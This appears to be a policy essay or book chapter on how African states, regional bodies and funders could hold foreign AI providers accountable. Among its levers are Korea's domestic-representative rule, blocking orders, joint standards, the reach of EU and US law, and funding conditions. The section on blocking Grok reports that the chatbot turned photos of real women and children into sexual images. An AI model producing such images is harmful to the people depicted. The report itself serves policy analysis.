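A *domestic representative* is a person or firm that a foreign company must appoint in a country to answer to the authorities there. South Korea already required them under its privacy and telecoms laws. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, extends the requirement to AI companies with no address or office in the country.

According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, written for American exporters, a company must appoint a representative if it meets any one of three thresholds: revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million), or an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year. A company must also appoint one if it has been fined for disobeying a suspension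 or correction order.

In the column *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, 이 (2026), a lawyer at a Seoul firm, explains that the domestic representative has only three tasks. It submits the results of safety measures for the most advanced models, asks the ministry whether a system counts as "high-impact", and supports the safety measures for high-impact systems, including by checking that the documents are accurate and up to date. If the representative breaks the law while doing this work, the law treats the breach as the company's own. The first task may rarely come up, because the duties for advanced models start at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

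By 7 August 2026, more than six months after the law took effect, only Anthropic had both appointed a representative and completed its filing, according to ZDNet Korea's *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동* (2026). Google had applied and was correcting its paperwork, while OpenAI and others had not completed their filings. The ministry planned to meet the companies before the end of the year to find out why. People in the industry suggested that the companies saw no urgency because they already had working contacts with the ministry, and that some were waiting for parliament to amend the rule.

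The penalty gives companies little reason to comply quickly. 이 reports a fine of 20 million won, about $13,000, no matter how often a company fails to appoint anyone. The ministry is also generally holding back fines for at least the first year, except after serious harm such as a death.

A representative can also do little more than receive mail. Under the similar rule in Korea's privacy law, 16 foreign companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had appointed a law firm or another company even though they had Korean subsidiaries. The privacy regulator advised them to appoint the subsidiaries instead. The proposed amendment to the AI law would also give priority to local subsidiaries and require a named contact whom officials can always reach.

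A commentary for the IAPP calls the Korean law "largely an empty shell" and argues that its thresholds exempt all but the largest technology companies. The criticism of the thresholds seems too harsh, since $6.6 million in AI revenue is not much for a company that sells models worldwide. The criticism of the law's effect on patients is stronger. In November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won argued that the law leaves unclear who bears which duty, according to 김 (2026) in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*. Kang also argued that it lacks procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating victims when an AI system causes an accident. The representative's three tasks do not include taking complaints from injured people.

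Kenya could copy the rule, and the revenue thresholds would probably cover the same large companies, because only the user threshold refers to people inside the country. Getting those companies to comply would be harder. Suppose a law firm in Nairobi charges $20,000 a year to act as representative, and the provider earns $40,000 a year from 40 Kenyan deployers. The fee would take half the provider's Kenyan revenue, before any other compliance costs.

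One representative for the whole East African Community, a bloc of eight countries, would make more sense. The EU already accepts a single representative for 27. Kenya could also make the appointment a condition of selling to public hospitals, so a company that refused would lose a contract instead of risking a small fine. For the woman near Kisumu, the representative's most useful duty would be to accept reports of harm from patients and clinics and answer them by a deadline, which Korea did not require.

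### Blocking Grok

Indonesia and Malaysia got a faster response with a much blunter measure. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and available through his social network, X. In early January 2026, users were asking it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images. Malaysia's communications regulator sent a notice to X on 3 January and another to xAI on 8 January, and found the replies "insufficient to prevent harm or ensure legal compliance", according to Fortune (2026). On 9 January, X limited image generation to paying users.

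| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocks Grok |
| 15 January | The Philippines announces a ban |
| 21 January | Malaysian officials meet X |
| 23 January | Malaysia restores access |
| 1 February | Indonesia announces that it is restoring access, with conditions |

None of the three governments waited for an AI law. They had blocked websites before, over pornography, gambling and illegal sales, so they already had the legal powers and the experience, Trajano (2026) explains in *Grok*, a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore. Trajano rejects religious conservatism as the explanation, since other conservative countries faced the same images and did not act as aggressively. The Philippines treated the images as a cybercrime involving the sexual exploitation of children.

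Malaysia's main objection was that X's safeguards relied largely on users reporting images that had already been made. The regulator lifted the block once X confirmed that it had added security measures, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). In Indonesia, X promised in writing to strengthen technical safeguards, limit some features, tighten its policies and their enforcement, and set up incident procedures, according to MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026). The Indonesian official in charge told Antara that the ministry considered the promise "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision".

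The two governments' blocks lasted about two and three weeks and produced the kind of commitments that Nigeria's regulators spent years pursuing in other cases. But both governments restored access on the company's assurances, so the public record is clearer about what X promised than about what Grok would now refuse. Officials could have checked by submitting the same few hundred requests before and after the changes and publishing the share that still produced a sexual image.

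It is also hard to tell how much the blocks achieved on their own. Grok faced a worldwide backlash that month, and Britain was investigating it. X had restricted image generation before the first block, although critics told the Associated Press that this did not fully solve the problem (Fortune, 2026). Indonesia also has around 280 million people, so a company that responds to it might not respond as quickly to Kenya, and certainly not to Malawi.

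The block also cut off everyone who used Grok for something harmless. Trajano warns that people may get around a block or move to services with even weaker safeguards. Users can often get around one with a virtual private network, which makes their connection appear to come from another country. Those most likely to do so may include the people the government is most trying to stop.

Blocking orders are a more serious threat to free expression in countries where governments already silence critics than in Britain, the subject of Musk's complaint. Musk had an obvious interest in calling restrictions on his product censorship, but the same kind of order that blocks a tool for making abusive images can block a newspaper. Nigeria blocked Twitter for seven months from June 2021, after the company deleted a post by the president, and the court of the West African bloc ECOWAS later ruled the ban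 unlawful. A block is easier to defend if it has a clear basis in law, covers only the dangerous function where that is possible, expires unless a court renews it, and has published conditions for restoring access.

Blocking would work poorly for the messaging service. The women reach the American company only through the non-profit's server. If Kenya blocked that server's connection to the company, it would stop the replies of all 40 deployers, including services with no fault. Ordering the non-profit to stop AI replies about headaches would protect the same women with much less disruption. The harm is also harder for officials to see than it was with the Grok images, which were public, because a dangerous reply stays on the patient's phone.

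### Can countries that use AI set its standards together?

In *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, a 2024 post for the Oxford Business Law Blog, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer divide the world into "developer states", mainly the United States and China, and "deployer states", whose companies adapt models made elsewhere. They are optimistic about what deployer states can do at home. Local deployers tend to be numerous and fairly small, so a government can sanction them without help from abroad, and those that follow the rules have a reason to report competitors that don't. Regulators also face less competition from rich companies for skilled staff.

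This fits Kenya's record of fining local organisations, but it understates how hard hiring is. When Hacker and colleagues wrote, the EU had planned €46.5 million for its AI Office and Britain €116 million for its safety institute. Kenya's data commissioner has a far smaller budget for all of its work.

They are more cautious about developers. Only a few "regulatory oligarchs" can enforce their rules abroad, so they suggest that other states form coalitions in the international bodies that write technical standards. Those bodies usually give each country one vote, whatever its size. A standard is voluntary by itself, but it gains force when a large market relies on it. Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, for instance, a company that follows a recognised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law.

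The votes can block a draft at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where a draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes cast are negative. If 40 countries voted, 11 could stop it. But stopping a bad draft is much easier than writing a good one, which requires specialists who can attend meetings for years. Large technology companies can afford to send them. Kenya also has no vote in the European bodies that write the standards for Article 40, although those bodies often adopt ISO texts.

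A standard can easily measure the wrong thing, too. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that ISO/IEC 42001, the main standard for managing AI, certifies an organisation's processes and documents, not the behaviour of its AI systems. A provider could hold the certificate even if its model misread half the Swahili words for swelling. Deployers would gain more from a standard test report that listed the languages tested, the number of questions, who marked the answers and how many answers were dangerous. Twenty countries could then ask for the same document, and a hospital could compare two models without commissioning its own study.

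Joint purchasing by health ministries might work sooner. The non-profit spends $3,650 a year on its model and has to accept the provider's terms. If 20 ministries each spent $100,000 a year, they could offer a $2 million annual contract and insist on results for Swahili or Hausa, notice of changes and a named person to call after an accident. Hacker and colleagues mention pooled demand as a source of bargaining power but doubt whether such investments will pay off. Ministries with different budgets, languages and election dates would also struggle to agree on one purchase.

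### What African institutions could supply

The African Union can propose common rules but cannot fine a company, though some regional blocs have stronger powers. COMESA, a trade bloc of 21 countries that includes Kenya and Egypt, has a competition commission that can investigate and fine companies for anti-competitive or misleading conduct affecting more than one member. If a provider advertised a model as reliable in Swahili without having tested it, the commission could plausibly treat this as a consumer-protection case. It would need evidence of how the model performs, but it has no special expertise in testing models.

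The African Continental Free Trade Area offers a broader basis for holding foreign providers to account. African leaders adopted its *Protocol on Digital Trade* in February 2024, and the protocol takes effect once 22 countries have ratified it. It covers data transfers, consumer protection and emerging technologies, and an annex sets criteria for when the public interest justifies making a company disclose source code.

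A regulator would learn little from source code about how a frontier model answers a question about blurred vision, because the model's behaviour comes mostly from its training, not the surrounding software. States would gain more by adding a provision to the protocol to recognise each other's test reports and accept one representative for all of them. Negotiators could argue that this serves the protocol's purpose of helping African businesses trade across borders, since a Ghanaian health start-up could enter Kenya without repeating every test. But there is no guarantee that states would agree on strict tests, as governments hoping to attract AI companies might settle on the weakest version that everyone could accept.

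### When does the EU AI Act protect people in Africa?

The EU's AI Act can apply to an African organisation that has no office in Europe. Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU if their system's output "is used in the Union". Okoro and Radeljić work through four business situations.

| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A Lagos fintech sells credit scores to an EU bank | Probably, and the fintech may be a provider of a high-risk system |
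| A Nairobi bank buys a European system and uses it only in Africa | Not normally, though the vendor may pass on some requirements by contract |
| A Cairo company labels data or tests models for an EU provider | Not automatically, but its customer will probably demand records and access |
| A multinational uses one system in Europe and Africa | It depends on each subsidiary's role and where the group uses the results |

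Okoro and Radeljić note that the Act has no detailed test for what counts as "used", so it is uncertain whether the law covers a system when a European manager merely glances at a dashboard of Kenyan results.

This rule mostly protects people in Europe. The Lagos fintech would have to document its system for the bank in Frankfurt, but a person in Nigeria who was refused a loan by the same software would gain no rights under the Act. The replies to the woman near Kisumu come from a data centre in Ireland, but she reads them in Kenya, so they are not outputs used in the Union. The Act also doesn't generally control exports, so a European company could sell an African police force a system that it could not lawfully offer in Europe.

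Africans may benefit indirectly from EU enforcement, because a provider usually sells the same model everywhere. If the EU's AI Office makes a company fix a model that helps people build weapons, the fix will probably reach Kenya too. Article 55 also requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and its wording does not limit these to Europe, so a death in Kisumu could arguably count. But somebody would first have to tell the provider, and the AI Office would have no duty to investigate on a Kenyan family's behalf.

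Contracts can extend European requirements further than the law does. A Nairobi fintech with one EU customer may have to produce test results, records of changes and a plan for incidents, which its Kenyan customers could then ask to see. Okoro and Radeljić suggest that African regulators map their existing controls against such requirements, without treating EU law as a substitute for their own policy choices. A company that sells only to Kenyans has no European customer to demand these documents, and its users may well need the protection most.

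### American bills and American courts

Most frontier providers are in the United States. In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for regulating them but had passed none, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator that could evaluate dangerous models and block them. Blocking a model before release would protect Kenyans as much as Americans. However, an American regulator would probably test whether models help with weapons and cyberattacks long before it tested their obstetric advice in Swahili.

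One of the three, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This might help a Kenyan hospital if an AI agent deleted its records. The draft less clearly covers a wrong answer to a patient, since the model took no action and the patient decided what to do.

A claimant from abroad would face two further obstacles. American courts presume that a federal law applies only within the United States unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise. Claimants could argue that the careless training happened in California, but the provider would reply that the injury happened in Kenya. A judge may also dismiss a case that another country's courts are better placed to hear. In 1986 a New York judge dismissed the Bhopal gas disaster victims' claims against the American company Union Carbide so that Indian courts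 could hear them.

Courts elsewhere have been more willing to hear claims from people harmed abroad. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court let more than 1,800 Zambian villagers sue the mining group Vedanta in London over pollution, partly because they had little realistic chance of funding such a complex case in Zambia. Lawmakers could apply the same reasoning in an AI bill by letting foreign patients sue a provider where it is headquartered when they can't get a fair hearing in their own country. Without such a clause, the American bills would mainly make the model safer and do little for people it has already harmed.

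### Making safety a condition of funding

Galdon Clavell and Magaard believe funders are better placed to act than any of these governments. They estimate that dedicated funding for AI in international development comes to $350–600 million a year, mostly from about a dozen institutions. To their knowledge, none of these institutions makes independent evaluation a binding condition of funding. The World Bank's rules on environmental and social harm do not mention AI. Newer initiatives such as Current AI, which opened with $400 million, and Humanity AI, which has pledged $500 million over five years, have so far paid for research, advocacy and public education without requiring tests of deployed systems.

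Eticas's experience shows why audit agreements have to require publication. In 2019 and 2020, it audited a model that scored 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for risk, after the system's funder asked for an inspection. The model's main accuracy measure was high, at 0.94, but at the threshold that triggered alerts, it missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. It also scored children aged 16 and 17, although its training data included nobody their age. The institutions that commissioned the audit never released it, so caseworkers and families could not use its findings.

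Galdon Clavell and Magaard therefore propose five conditions for grants, loans and public contracts. They also discuss a partnership that Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced in May 2026. It is worth $200 million in grants, model credits and technical support for health, education and economic mobility in low- and middle-income countries. The examples below show how the five conditions could apply to this partnership, but the partners have not agreed to these terms.

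| Condition | What it could mean for a health project in the partnership |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluation, scaled to the risk and paid for in the project budget | An evaluator whom neither Anthropic nor the grantee chose tests the service before launch and every year |
| Measure effects on people, not just the model | The evaluator counts missed danger signs and asks patients what they did next |
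| Add AI risk to the checks that funders already run | The foundation rejects a proposal that has no plan for emergencies at night |
| Agree on publication before anyone knows the results | The report appears within 90 days, without personal data or details that would help an attacker |
| Pay for tools that work with any model | Swahili test questions stay available if the service changes provider |

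If the partners spent 1% of the $200 million on shared tests, that $2 million would pay for 33 test sets at $60,000 each, the cost assumed earlier for a set of Swahili health questions.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard welcome the partnership's ambition but worry that many services will come to depend on one company's model, judged by that company's own benchmarks. They also ask what happens when the subsidised access ends. The messaging service could probably cover its own small bill, but a national service answering two million questions a day would pay $3.65 million a year at the same half-cent rate, and a ministry that had planned around free credits might have to close that service. A funder could require a budget for the years after the credits run out and a trial run on a second model.

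A large funder also has bargaining power with the provider that a small deployer lacks. The Gates Foundation could negotiate one set of terms for all its grantees, including an incident contact and continued access during a dispute, which a charity is unlikely to get alone.

### Objections to giving funders this role

Kenyans did not elect the Gates Foundation and cannot vote it out if it sets bad conditions. The foundation already influences their health care by choosing which services to pay for, so requiring a published test gives the public more information than it has now. But choosing what to test is also a political decision. A foundation in Seattle might measure how many questions a service answers, while patients in Kisumu care more about whether a nurse picks up the phone. The health ministry and patients' groups should approve the measures before the work begins.

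Conditions set abroad can also become another form that local teams must fill in to satisfy foreign experts. Galdon Clavell and Magaard acknowledge this danger and want evaluators to come from the regions where the systems run. That will take time because those regions have so few evaluators. In the meantime, a funder could pair a foreign firm with a Kenyan university and require the university to lead the second evaluation.

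The evidence that such conditions work is mixed, even leaving aside Eticas's commercial interest in audits. After medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, registrations tripled within two years. Among large American heart trials, the share reporting a benefit fell from 57% before compulsory registration to 8% afterwards. This suggests that researchers had been choosing flattering results, though other changes in medicine over the same period may explain part of the fall. But when New York City required audits of AI hiring tools, fewer than 5% of the employers covered published one. A condition will produce little more than paperwork if nobody checks it or if it lets an organisation pick an easy measure.

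The conflict of interest is greatest when the provider supplies the money. OpenAI paid for the first Penda study, and Meta is supporting data-protection training in Nigeria after its settlement with the regulator there. An evaluator who hopes for another contract from Anthropic has a reason to judge Anthropic's model leniently, even if nobody asks for it. The partners could reduce this problem by putting the evaluation money in a fund that neither controls, having an outside panel choose the evaluators, and writing the right to publish into each contract.

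Funders can also withdraw. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite the Demographic and Health Surveys as an example of what long-term funding can build. The American aid agency USAID had funded the surveys since 1984, and they gave about ninety countries comparable health data. The American government terminated the programme in February 2025. Tests and trained evaluators that belong to a local university would be more likely to survive such a decision.

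### Speed, cost, legitimacy and reach

| Lever | Speed | Cost | Legitimacy | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic representative | Months to years | Small for the state; a yearly fee for the provider | Strong if parliament passes the rule | Companies that want to keep the market |
| Blocking | Days | Small for the state, large for users | Depends on the law, the limits and the right to appeal | Consumer apps; cuts off every deployer of a hosted model |
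| Joint standards or purchasing | Years | Experts, travel and negotiation | Governments consent, though companies may write the drafts | Providers that need the standard or the contract |
| EU and US law | Years to pass, then possibly quick | Little for African states | Africans did not elect the lawmakers | The model itself, but rarely its local failures |
| Funder conditions | One grant cycle | Evaluators' fees | Weak unless local bodies help set them | Funded projects only |

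For the messaging service, funder conditions look most promising because the non-profit depends on grants. Its funder could require Swahili tests this year without waiting for Kenya's parliament or a standards committee. Blocking is better kept for harm that is severe, obvious and continuing, where even a two-week delay would be too long. Neither would do much about a model that can help someone make a weapon. Pressure from Brussels or Washington is likely to matter far more there than a funder's conditions.

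These measures leave a large gap in commercial services. A Nairobi lender might take no grants, have no European customers and run a downloaded model on its own computers. A representative could answer questions about the model but could not withdraw it, and Kenya would have no connection to the provider to block. If the lender's software turned away women who would have repaid their loans, the authorities could still act against the lender, but hardly anyone could make the foreign provider help.
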